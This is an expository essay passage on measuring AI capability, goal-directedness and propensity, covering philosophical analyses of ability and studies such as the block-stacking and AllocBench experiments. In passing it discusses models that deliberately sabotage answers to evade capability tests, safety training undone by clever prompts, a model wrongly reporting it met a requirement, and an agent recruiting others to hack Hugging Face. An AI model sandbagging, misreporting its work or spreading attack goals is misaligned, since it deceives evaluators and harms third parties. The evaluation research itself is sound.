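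A defender of universal intelligence can reply that nobody would choose a dogmatic machine. Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural, but the search for a natural one had not succeeded when they wrote in 2015. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to derive a probability for each machine from how easily machines can simulate one another, which required probabilities that remain stable under this process, but none exist. Another option is to accept only machines with short translators to and from a trusted machine, but then someone has to choose the trusted machine.

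Requiring short translators would also give little protection against a dogma of doing nothing. In Leike and Hutter's construction, the translator that runs a dogmatic machine on an ordinary one has to include a description of the favored policy, and "do nothing" takes very few bits to describe. The translator that runs the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one needs only seven bits if the usual mixture keeps a 1% share.

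Using universal intelligence therefore requires judging which worlds are plausible, much as using optimization power requires choosing a default distribution. The measure can still support modest comparisons. Legg and Hutter reported that natural choices of machine made little difference to their ranking of simple learners.

### Comparing a policy with random ones

The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a measure of goal-directed intelligence that links universal intelligence to optimization power. *PreDCA*, a summary of one of Kosoy's talks, gives it in a simple form:

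g = −log₂ (chance that a random policy does at least as well at the goal) − K(goal)

The first term is the score from *Measuring Optimization Power*, applied to a policy instead of an outcome, with randomly drawn policies replacing the default distribution. A policy's performance can be its average over many environments, as in universal intelligence.

Suppose a random policy picks one button for each of the eight panels. Only one such policy in 8⁸, or about 17 million, gets the 8 every time, so the worker scores 24 bits before the deduction for the goal. Here are the scores for four systems, again before the deduction:

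| System | Average reward | Bits if the goal is high reward | Bits if the goal is low reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 8 | 24 | 0 |
| Jammed button | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Stubborn idler | 4.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Saboteur | 1 | 0 | 24 |

The saboteur can now get credit for its skill, because we can look for the goal that best explains its behavior. The deduction keeps this freedom from making everything look intelligent. *PreDCA* notes that a table is perfect at being exactly the table it is, but describing a goal that specific takes so many bits that the deduction cancels the score.

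In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda: Status 2023*, Kosoy (2023) considers versions that draw random policies from random programs, so policies with short programs turn up often. This helps with Armstrong's number-printing agent, which scored about 66 bits of optimization for printing 0. A very short program can print 0, so random programs would often do as well as the agent, and it would score only a few bits.

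Kosoy slightly prefers a version that replaces the random draw with the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy. It subtracts the complexity of both the goal and the reference machine behind the prior. Any advantage from a dogmatic machine is now offset by the machine's complexity, because describing the machine requires describing the policy it favors. A policy also cannot score much more than the length of its own shortest program, since that program does as well as the policy. Doing nothing takes only a very short program, so it scores close to zero however dogmatic the prior is.

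One reader objected that a powerful optimizer can have a short program. An algorithm that searches through plans for an astronomically long time might pursue its goal extremely well and still get a low score. Kosoy agreed, and expected this version to be only a toy model. A more realistic one would account for computing time as well as program length.

None of these changes helps the stubborn idler. Its score depends on the length of the shortest program that behaves as it does, and a program that does nothing can be very short. The idler's search software could run to millions of lines without making that shortest program any longer.

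## Capacity as what a system would do if it tried

The stubborn idler has the same search software as the worker, but it scores no higher than a machine with no software on measures based on its outcomes or its policy. An obvious remedy is to ask what the idler would do if it tried to get the 8. This is the *conditional analysis* of ability: a system can do something if it would succeed were it to try.

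The analysis explains why a sleeping pianist can play. She behaves no differently from a sleeper who has never had a lesson, but if both tried to play a sonata, only she would succeed. The conditional therefore identifies an unused capacity without relying on the notion of capacity. It also fits ordinary judgments about most people and most actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) points out that anyone who rejects the analysis has to explain why it comes so close to being right.

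The idea grew out of the debate about free will. David Hume wrote in 1748 that liberty is a power to act or not act as the will determines, and that everyone who is not a prisoner in chains has it. In 1912, G. E. Moore proposed that a person could have acted otherwise if they would have done so had they chosen to. This can be true even if earlier causes fixed what the person actually chose. Later philosophers mostly replaced choosing with trying because, as *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023) explains, people do some things without choosing to beforehand, and a deliberate choice can spoil a skilled performance. On the usual view, trying is the action itself, described in a way that leaves open whether it succeeds, rather than a separate event before the action.

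### Agents who cannot try

It can be true that someone would do something if they chose or tried to, even though they are unable to do it. In 1968, Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of red sugar balls that remind him of drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, but a pathological aversion stops him from choosing to, so he is unable to touch them. *Agents' Abilities* (Jaster 2020) discusses a coma patient who cannot raise her arm and a brainwashed cult member who cannot leave. Philosophers usually judge a conditional by considering the situations in which its "if" clause holds and picking the one most like the actual situation. In the nearest situation in which the coma patient tries to raise her arm, she is awake and raises it, so it is true that she would raise her arm if she tried, even though she is unable to.

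The sleeping pianist passes the test in the same way, because she too is awake in the nearest situation in which she tries. The analysis's best example and its best-known counterexample therefore have the same structure. Jaster accepts that a world-famous juggler in a coma can still juggle in one good sense. The objection is that the juggler cannot juggle in another, equally good sense, and a single conditional cannot express both senses.

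We could add that the agent must also be able to try, but then we have to explain that ability too, and using the same analysis to do so leads to a circle or a regress. Kittle argues that this problem is especially bad for versions of the analysis based on trying. If trying is simply acting, then asking whether Lehrer can try to take a sweet is the same as asking whether he can take one.

Two attempts to say when someone can try face counterexamples. Roderick Chisholm required only that no prior cause guarantee that the person will not try. Kittle gives the example of Kasumi, who has unknowingly entered a prize draw and has a 0.01% chance of getting a phone call saying she has won a car. The call never comes. Nothing guaranteed that she would not confirm her details, and confirming them would have secured the prize, but this was never in her power. Christopher Peacocke required that trying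 be a close possibility, one that we cannot safely rule out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a person whose aversion to the sweet is only a passing mood. The mood could easily have lifted, but while it lasts the person still cannot take the sweet.

### Abilities that fail or vanish when tried

The conditional can also be false of someone who has the ability. When a good golfer tries an easy putt and misses, it is false that she would have made it if she had tried, but one miss does not show that she cannot sink easy putts. Philosophers use the term *mask* for whatever prevents someone from exercising an ability she has, such as a swimmer's cramp or a singer's hoarseness.

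Adding "and nothing interferes" makes the analysis trivial, because if anything that causes failure counts as interference, the analysis implies that everyone can do everything. Listing the possible interfering factors, or masks, does not work either. Jaster imagines two darts players who each hit the bull's eye seven times in ten but fail in completely different conditions. They share an ability, although no single list of favorable conditions defines it for both.

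Trying to do something can sometimes prevent it. A tennis professional who concentrates too hard on a stroke may lose the flow it needs, and a good dancer may flail from nerves when she tries to dance. Chisholm suggested that a person might achieve one thing by trying to do another, so the dancer can dance if she would do so by trying to follow the music. Machines allow more extreme cases, such as an idler whose search software erases itself whenever anyone asks for the 8. The idler has everything it needs to find the best button, but a direct test can't show this because it erases the software.

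A defender of the conditional analysis can answer the golfer case, but not the coma case, by restricting the analysis to *specific* abilities, which depend on the agent's present situation. A trained tennis player at the service line with a racket and ball has the specific ability to serve. Miles from any court and without a racket, the same player has only the *general* ability. The defender can then say that the golfer lacked the specific ability to sink that putt. But the coma patient also lacks the specific ability to raise her arm, and the analysis still implies that she has it. Treating an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries does not solve this, since Vetter and Jaster (2017) show in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this view has some of the same problems.

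### Ability as a proportion of successes

Jaster replaces the single conditional with a proportion. An agent has the ability to do something if it succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which it intends to do it. The golfer can sink easy putts because she does so in most of these situations, and one miss hardly matters. Her record of actual putts is only evidence of how often she succeeds across all of them.

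Which situations are relevant depends on what the speaker wants to know. For the pianist's general ability, we hold her training fixed and let temporary facts vary, including whether she is asleep. She intends to play in many of these situations and usually succeeds. For her specific ability at three in the morning, we also hold her sleep fixed, and no situation remains in which she intends to play. The proportion of successes would be zero divided by zero, which Jaster treats as lacking the ability. Likewise, the juggler in a coma has the general ability to juggle but lacks the specific one, a distinction we could not draw with the single conditional.

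A proportion also allows for degrees of ability. Jaster combines reliability, R, which is how often the agent performs the act at all, with achievement, A, which is how well it does so on average, counting failures as zero:

Success rate = (m × R) + (n × A)

The weights m and n depend on what matters in the context. Suppose one pianist gets through a piece in nine situations out of ten, with a quality of 0.5 each time, and another gets through it in six out of ten, with a quality of 0.9. Their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and their achievements are 0.45 and 0.54. If both weights are one half, the first pianist scores about 0.68 and the second 0.57. A listener who cares only about achievement would prefer the second.

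Counting situations does not work when there are infinitely many of them. Jaster notes that a person's hair could be any length in a continuous range, so there are infinitely many situations in which the person intends to jump and infinitely many in which they jump. The proposed solution is to measure regions of possible situations by how similar the situations are, or to use probabilities. Either way, someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of situation. Legg and Hutter needed a reference machine to make the same decision for environments, and Jaster's account resembles their weighted average over environments.

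The important difference is that Jaster averages only over situations where the agent intends to succeed. The stubborn idler never presses a button, so every panel produces one of its eight outcomes at random, and the idler averages 4.5. In situations where it intends to get the 8, it always does. To find such situations, we have to let its stubbornness vary, as we let the pianist's sleep vary. This seems reasonable if the stubbornness is a setting someone could change, but less so if it is a permanent part of the design.

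Many things have abilities without intending anything. Kittle cites an elevator that can carry three thousand pounds and an asteroid that can cause a mass extinction. Jaster covers machines by replacing the intention with any trigger to which the behavior is a successful response. A toaster can toast bread because it usually does so when someone puts bread in, which is what its designers built it to do. The natural trigger for a language model is a request, but when a model answers one badly, we do not know whether it was unable to do the task or was doing something else.

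### A substitute for trying in language models

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin adapt the conditional analysis to deal with this uncertainty. Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed were it to "try". In their sense, a model tries to add when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at adding. They do not assume that models have intentions.

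They identify the model with its architecture and trained parameters. Everything else belongs to the *background conditions*, including the wording of the prompt, the procedure that picks words using the model's scores, and any filter on the output. These conditions are like the lighting in a room where an expert inspects vases for forgeries. Bad light may spoil the expert's performance, but it does not remove the expertise. In full, a model can do X if, under some background conditions and across a range of suitable questions, it reliably succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained as directed at X.

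Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners use a simpler definition, on which a model has a capability if it succeeds reliably under some conditions. But success can be a coincidence. If a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the model gives the right answer only because it was told to say 57. Real cases are harder to spot. The language model BERT did well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using shortcuts such as checking how many words the sentences shared. GPT-4 had memorized most of a dataset that researchers used to test causal reasoning.

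Their test for trying is that the output should change when the problem changes, for instance from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34, but not when only the wording changes, for instance to "the sum of 23 and 34". A model that obeys the order to say 57 fails because it keeps saying 57 after the numbers change. A model that picks random numbers between 50 and 60 fails because its answer usually changes with the wording. The output need not be correct, since a model can try to add and fail.

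An evaluation then has four steps:

1. Decide what counts as success and write many questions.
2. Put the questions to the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that fail a test for trying, which the evaluator has fixed in advance.
4. Credit the model with the capability if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the questions that remain.

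Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 chemistry questions and answers 54 of the other 60 correctly. It would score 54% on an ordinary test, but it succeeds 90% of the time when it tries. If it had refused 97 questions and answered the other three correctly, its perfect record would be weak evidence of its ability. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries only rarely.

Harding and Sharadin's distinction also clarifies what common techniques do. Putting solved examples in a prompt helps a model try the intended task, while asking it to reason step by step makes it more likely to succeed once it tries. Training on human ratings makes a model much less likely to try to write hate speech, but leaves its capacity to do so mostly intact. As evidence, they note that clever prompts get around such training and that a little further training undoes it.

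Harding and Sharadin would compare models under the conditions in which each does best, because the same prompt may suit one model and handicap another. If an evaluator puts the answers in the prompt, a model that copies them is not trying to do the task, so its outputs do not count. A company that will always use one prompt and one filter may care only about what the model can do with those in place. A perfect filter would stop the combined system from producing harmful text, but the model itself would keep its general ability.

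### Does the substitute work?

The two-part test can fail even on addition. Changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 changes the problem but not the answer, so a perfect adder answers 57 both times and seems not to be trying. Evaluators can avoid this by using only changes that alter the correct answer.

A struggling model is a more serious problem for the test. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 long multiplications right and guesses at the rest, giving a new answer whenever the wording changes. The test discards the 40 guesses as non-attempts, which raises the model's success rate from 60% to 100%. The number of discarded outputs doesn't show whether they are refusals, which are weak evidence about capacity, or helpless guesses, which are much stronger evidence.

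Deliberate failure can make the test err in the other direction. A model that always adds one to the correct sum answers 58 to 23 + 34 and 59 to 24 + 34, whatever the wording. It passes both parts of the test but gets every answer wrong, so an evaluator might conclude that it cannot add. The definition avoids this mistake, because "giving the sum plus one" explains the outputs better than "adding". But the evaluator has to think of that explanation, which could be hard if the model sabotaged its answers more subtly.

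Harding and Sharadin offer the test as one way to apply their definition. They acknowledge that almost any change to a passage changes the task of translating it, and that behavior alone cannot settle which explanation is best. They suggest also looking inside the model. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* describes a similar approach, which alters a model's internal representations of linguistic properties to study how the model uses them in particular tasks. If an alteration changes the answers in the expected way, the model was probably relying on that property rather than a shortcut.

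Lehrer's problem arises again for a model trained so effectively that no prompt could make it try to write hate speech. Perhaps the model would still succeed if it tried, but Harding and Sharadin think we would want to say that the training had removed the ability. To solve this, they could adopt Matthew Mandelkern and colleagues' requirement that some suitable action be "practically available" to the agent. They measure availability for a language model by the probability that it produces text that counts as the action.

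Kittle had already criticized this repair as an account of human ability. Mandelkern and colleagues count an action as available if the agent could reasonably decide in favor of it. Kittle objects that someone with an unrecognized phobia could decide to take a red sweet and still be unable to try. Kittle also argues that any such condition makes the conditional unnecessary, because a correct account of being able to try would already be an account of being able to act.

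The circularity objection is weaker against Harding and Sharadin, because they treat "trying" as a way of explaining outputs, and probabilities can be measured. But their repair makes capacity depend on how likely the model is to use it, which the conditional analysis was supposed to avoid. If a model wrote malware in only one answer in a million under the best prompt, it would count as barely able to write malware, even if the malware always worked.

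Other recent work on evaluation describes capability without reference to trying. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance across questions with similar demands. The method in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* infers a profile of underlying abilities from a model's results. With these approaches, evaluators don't have to identify attempts. However, a model that always refuses also has a stable pattern of performance, so the first definition again makes the stubborn idler look incapable.

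### How much help counts

What a system "could" do also depends on how much we allow to change. The panel illustrates five grades:

| Grade of "could" | What changes | Example on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | Nothing | The worker finds the 8 |
| With a better prompt | The request | The ordinary idler finds the 8 when someone asks |
| With tools | The equipment | The adviser gets the 8 with a robot arm |
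| After further training | The system, through other people's work | A random presser learns to trace wires from worked examples |
| After learning for itself | The system, through its own experience | A learner tries each button and remembers the best |

Partial help can show why a model fails. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) studies multimodal models, which handle both images and text. It compares a model's performance on a task without help, with correct answers to the task's prerequisites, and with false ones. For example, a model might fail to say how much taller one bar in a chart is than another, but succeed when given the two heights. In that case, the model could already subtract but had trouble reading the chart.

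Tools make it less clear whose capacity we are measuring. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what people can do with it, since inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with a model that could not create it alone. They also treat a model that has been trained further as a new model. But if very little training produces a skill, this is indirect evidence that the old model already had it, and the amount of computation required may indicate how hard the skill was to bring out. Many experiments on unused capacity depend on this inference.

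Help can also contain the solution. The instruction "press the fifth button" supplies all 3 bits needed to identify the best of the eight buttons, while "trace the wires" leaves the system to work out which one it is. A system that follows the first instruction shows only that it can press a named button. Similarly, a training set can contain nearly all of the skill that a system later displays.

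*On Potential Cognitive Abilities in the Machine Kingdom* (José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, 2013) distinguishes the actual abilities a machine has now from the potential abilities it could acquire. When people speak of a child's potential, they usually mean how quickly and how probably the child would acquire an ability. Without similar limits on speed and probability, the notion is empty for computers. A *universal computer* can run any program it is given, so with enough memory and time, a blank laptop could become a chess champion, a translator or anything else a program can be. Potential in this unlimited sense cannot rank universal computers, because they all have the same amount.

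Useful comparisons require limits on the time and kinds of experience available. Suppose a machine can watch a thousand chess games but can't be given a finished chess program. A blank laptop would learn nothing, while a good learning program might become a strong player. The result still depends on which experiences we allow and how likely each is, so measuring potential ability requires choosing environments, just as measuring universal intelligence does.

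### Influence without intelligence

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of capacity in 2005 that requires neither trying nor a goal. They called it *empowerment*:

Empowerment = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action and S′ is the state its sensors later register. The *mutual information*, I, is the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about that state. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, but the formula uses whichever mix of actions gives the largest value, so the result doesn't depend on the agent's actual policy.

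On the panel, the best mix is to press all eight buttons equally often. The outcome then has 3 bits of uncertainty, and knowing which button the agent pressed removes all of it. If each press worked only half the time and otherwise produced a random outcome, empowerment would fall to 0.78 bits. It would be zero if every button led to the same outcome. Longer sequences of actions can give more influence. For example, pressing one button on each of two separate panels has 64 possible results, or 6 bits.

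Here is how empowerment on one panel compares with what each system would achieve if it aimed for the 8:

| System | Result if it aimed for the 8 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | Finds it | 3 bits |
| Stubborn idler | Finds it | 3 bits |
| Saboteur | Finds it | 3 bits |
| Random presser | Hits it one time in eight | 3 bits |
| Adviser, alone | Finds it but cannot press | 0 bits |
| Jammed button | Cannot aim for anything | 0 bits |

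Empowerment measures how much influence is available to a system, however badly the system would use it. The stubborn idler therefore gets a full score for influence it never uses, which no measure of its policy could give it. But the random presser gets the same score even though it can't trace a wire, and the adviser gets no credit for knowing the answer.

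## How far a system uses its capacity: goal-directedness and propensity

Neither empowerment nor universal intelligence measures the gap between what the stubborn idler can do and what it does. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) treats the use of capacity as a separate quantity. It defines *goal-directedness* as a system's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, where a *propensity* is a tendency to behave in a certain way when able to. Earlier work on AI often equated goal-directedness with success at a task, so a weak system using all of its ability could look the same as a strong one using little of it.

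### Use as a ratio

The formula compares what a system gains over chance with what it could have gained:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance at that capacity − random performance)

Performance is the average total reward, and random performance is that average when every action is chosen at random. The score is 0 for a system that does no better than chance and 1 for one that does as well as its capacity allows. A score above 1 would mean that the evaluator had underestimated the system's capacity.

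To apply this to the eight-button world, suppose a system can learn a button's value only by inspecting it, and may press only a button it has inspected. Pressing at random averages 4.5. Inspecting two buttons and pressing the better one averages 6, and inspecting all eight guarantees the 8. A system that could inspect all eight but stops at two scores (6 − 4.5) / (8 − 4.5) = 0.43. A system that can inspect only two also averages 6, but it scores 1 because 6 is the best average it can achieve.

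| Buttons it can inspect | Buttons it inspects | Average outcome | Best possible average | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| 8 | 4 | 7.2 | 8 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 7.2 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

The score depends on results rather than effort. A system that makes half the inspections it could gets 77% of the possible gain, because the early inspections help most.

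The stubborn idler scores 0, and the saboteur, which always gets the 1, scores −1. The random presser has no score. It cannot trace wires, so its best possible average is also 4.5, which makes the ratio zero divided by zero.

### The block-stacking study

To use the formula on a language model, an evaluator has to estimate the best the model could do, which can't be inferred from its ordinary performance alone. Everitt and colleagues split a task into subtasks and test the model on each one separately. They then calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed each subtask as well as it did in those tests.

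Their models stacked virtual blocks between 5 and 10 centimeters high. A measuring action returned a block's height with a random error, typically around a tenth of the height. The instructions explained that repeated measurements would give a better estimate and that there was no limit on their number. There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them.
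- Cognitive effort: starting from known heights, divide all the blocks between two towers so that the lower tower is as high as possible.
- Plan and execute: build those two towers as well, despite a 20% chance that any action changes at random and a 20% chance that a distracting passage from Wikipedia appears.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

In the information-gathering subtask, a model estimates the height of a single block. Everitt and colleagues recorded each model's errors on this subtask and used them to simulate the whole task. Suppose the true heights are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.8 centimeters, and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.1. The estimates are then 8.8, 7.7 and 7.9, so the simulated model picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 16.8 centimeters instead of 17. The average over 10,000 simulations is the best performance at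 that capacity. For the other tasks, the simulations also used how many arrangements a model could generate, how accurately it compared them, and how reliably it built the chosen one.

The study covered eight models: Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash; OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did 30 runs of every task and subtask with three, four and five blocks. Everitt and colleagues excluded runs that did not finish within a reasonable number of steps, usually about a hundred.

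Most models did not fully use their capacity, often because they measured too little. All eight took significantly fewer measurements per block when estimating heights was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then built a poor pair of towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. They seemed to fall slightly short on two of the tasks, but the margin was too small to be sure.

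Another possible explanation is that a longer task confuses the model by filling its context. Everitt and colleagues checked this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task, although the conversation was at least as long. Length therefore explains at most part of the shortfall.

The goal-directedness scores also differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as well as predicted from their separate abilities. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers but did no better than the others on the whole task, so they scored lower on goal-directedness.

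The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Apart from the Gemini models, they also ranked similarly in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes this kind of persistence as one of three dimensions of agency that are independent of intelligence. The other two are how rigidly a system keeps its preferences and how far it can proceed without human oversight.

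Everitt and colleagues also changed the instructions. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer did not matter made it perform worse, especially with five blocks. But even the encouraged model stayed far below the level predicted from its subtask results. They ran this test only on Gemini 2.0 Flash and only for information gathering.

The method assumes that subtasks demand less goal-directedness than whole tasks. If a model also uses less than its full capacity on the subtasks, it looks less capable than it is, and its score comes out too high. On the panel, a system that could inspect eight buttons but inspects two even when inspection is its only task would seem able to inspect only two, and would score 1. The stubborn idler would do nothing in either kind of test, so neither would reveal its capacity.

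### What later experiments add

These eight models date from early 2025 or before. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to evaluate. Researchers have since tested newer models and looked more closely at why a capable system underperforms.

A system that performs poorly may be acting on false beliefs rather than holding back effort. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model, move step by step through grids towards a goal square. The model could see the whole grid, and it made more mistakes when the grid was larger or had more walls. The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity, to reconstruct the map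 the model seemed to be using. The best probes identified about 70–75% of the squares correctly. They usually placed the agent and the goal close to their true positions, but were poor at locating walls.

On average, 58% of the model's mistaken moves would have been optimal on its own decoded map. The figure was 88% in grids with few walls and 37% in full mazes. On this evidence, many mistakes came from an inaccurate map of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. The 58% probably overstates how many, because there are only four possible moves and often more than one is optimal, so some mistakes will be optimal on an inaccurate map by chance. The true map also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the decoded one did, at 87% against 83%.

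A model can have relevant information and fail to act on it. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes agents that sometimes fail to use a tool even when their internal activity indicates that the task requires one. A simple probe can read this signal, and starting the model's reply according to the probe's prediction improved the balance between accuracy and efficiency.

Wang and Xu (2026), in *AllocBench*, found a large gap between having a skill and using it in more recent models. In their game, 60 items of eight types arrive one at a time. A player may keep up to three types, and earns a point for the current item and every later item of a type it keeps. Three types are common and five are rare, but the player does not know which. A player therefore does better to wait until a type appears again before keeping it. This policy averaged 43.0 points on such sequences,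 while keeping types at first sight averaged 34.6.

Wang and Xu presented the same 24 sequences in four ways. In the simplest version, the items were colored balls. In the others they were mathematical problems, and keeping a type meant just claiming it, claiming it with a piece of code, or writing a script that had to work. The table shows how often each model kept a type the first time it appeared, out of all the types it kept:

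| Model | Colored balls | Problems, no code | Code required | Working script required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 33% | 99% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 0% | 92% | 99% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15% | 29% | 85% | 88% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24% | 0% | 39% | 100% |

All four models waited sensibly in the ball game but almost never when they had to write scripts. Wang and Xu conclude that the policy of waiting is suppressed in these models rather than absent. They suspect that training on unrelated coding problems, where a tool is never useful again, teaches models to concentrate on the current problem.

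The models' skill may also have been narrower than it looked. Wang and Xu trained a small Qwen model to wait in the ball game, which cut its first-sight choices from 74% to 6%, but it acted much as before when the items were mathematical problems. The larger models' skill extends further, since they did wait when they only had to claim a problem type, but it may not extend to deciding while writing code. Both GPT models also ran with reasoning switched off. Wang and Xu thought more reasoning was unlikely to close the gap, but they did not test this.

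*Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) tested motivating prompts more broadly, adding short prefixes to more than 1,300 tasks for five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Prefixes that called the task futile or meaningless reliably reduced effort and quality, as rated by another language model. Encouragement, promised rewards and similar prefixes had mixed effects, and raised effort more than quality. It therefore seems easier to make these models use less of their capacity than more, though they are no newer than those in the block-stacking study.

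A model's extra effort may not improve its results. Many recent models have a setting for how much reasoning to do, and *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher settings led agents to look up existing answers and check their own work more, but neither reliably improved results. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting reported that its output met a numerical requirement, but the automatic check rejected it. The same model passed at a low setting. Word counts and computing time are therefore poor substitutes for the ratio of actual to possible gain.

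### Serving other goals

A low score on the formula shows that a system did not fully use its capacity for the goal it was given. Everitt and colleagues point out that the system might have been pursuing another goal. Developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or finish promptly, and both goals conflict with measuring a block twenty times. People also balance an assigned task against saving energy.

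On the panel, a system's score can depend heavily on which goal it is measured against. Suppose a system loses one point for each inspection and must decide in advance how many to make. Two is the best number, because a third would raise the average outcome by only 0.75. A system that inspects two buttons scores 0.43 if the goal is a high outcome, but 1 if the goal is a high outcome minus the points lost to inspections.

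Arghal and colleagues observed a pull of this kind when they put a useless key in the grid. GPT-OSS-20B picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A system can also get a goal from another system. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, an AI agent gave hundreds of other agents the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and they adopted it.

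An evaluator who doesn't know a system's goal could try several and see which one best explains its behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, built a measure on this idea, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their *maximum entropy goal-directedness* works as follows:

1. Choose a possible goal and express it as a utility function.
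2. For each level of success that a policy could reach, find the most random policy that reaches it. This assumes as little as possible beyond the goal and a degree of competence.
3. From these policies, pick the one that best predicts the system's actual choices.
4. Score how much better it predicts them than a policy of acting at random, using the average logarithm of the probability given to each choice.

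Their example is a mouse that sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the average natural logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then −0.50. Giving each direction a probability of 0.5 yields −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the most possible with two options. In bits, the scores are 0.28 and 1.

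This measure doesn't separate use from capacity. The two systems that inspect two buttons produce the same outcomes equally often, so each scores about 0.32 bits out of a possible 3, although one could have inspected all eight. An evaluator could include the other system's limit in the model of the situation, but would have to know about it already. The saboteur scores 3 bits, the same as the worker, because a system that always avoids a goal is as predictable as one that always reaches it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a system a negative score instead.

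The result also depends heavily on which goals the evaluator considers. Scoring a language model on the goal of producing its own text, for example, would be uninformative, because the model meets that goal whatever it writes. MacDermott and colleagues also tested policies in a small grid with a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, success became easier and the score for reaching it fell. When they searched for the goal that best fitted the behavior, the score stayed high, because a policy that heads for the nearest goal squares behaves as it would if those squares were its only goal.

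### Are goals in the observer's description?

When a system's behavior fits both a broad goal and a narrow one, it is unclear which goal the system has. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that problems like this make it impossible to measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. We could distinguish these goals by changing the situation, but every goal can have further conditions, and nobody can list them all outside toy examples.

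They also argue that the answer depends on the evaluator's model. If every path leads the mouse into a black hole, moving at random gets it there as well as any other strategy. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole then depends on how the evaluator defines the mouse's choices and outcomes. With two mice, the best move for each may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too large to carry out.

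Looking inside a system may not show how goal-directed it is either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that networks can pursue the same goal through so many internal arrangements that the goal produces no shared pattern in their weights. In their view, a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits an observer's framework, not a property of the system alone. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar case about agency in general, since even the boundary between an agent and its environment depends on the observer's choice.

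Defenders of the measures can reply that a quantity can be relative without being arbitrary. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the ground, people can be right or wrong about it. Everitt and colleagues likewise state the goal, the reward and the subtasks in advance, so anyone who adopts the same choices can check their result without having to discover the model's ultimate goal. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that taking capacity into account could handle some of their awkward cases, such as a stone that "fails" to approach a piece of cheese because it cannot move.

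Models ranked similarly across the four block tasks, which is further evidence that the scores reflect something about the models, though all four tasks come from one small environment. The experiment with 1,000 networks is also limited evidence, because it was an attempt to read a goal from raw weights. Arghal and colleagues instead used a model's activity during a task, and they located the goal square fairly well. They had less success changing the model's moves by editing that activity, so it is uncertain how much the model relied on the decoded information.

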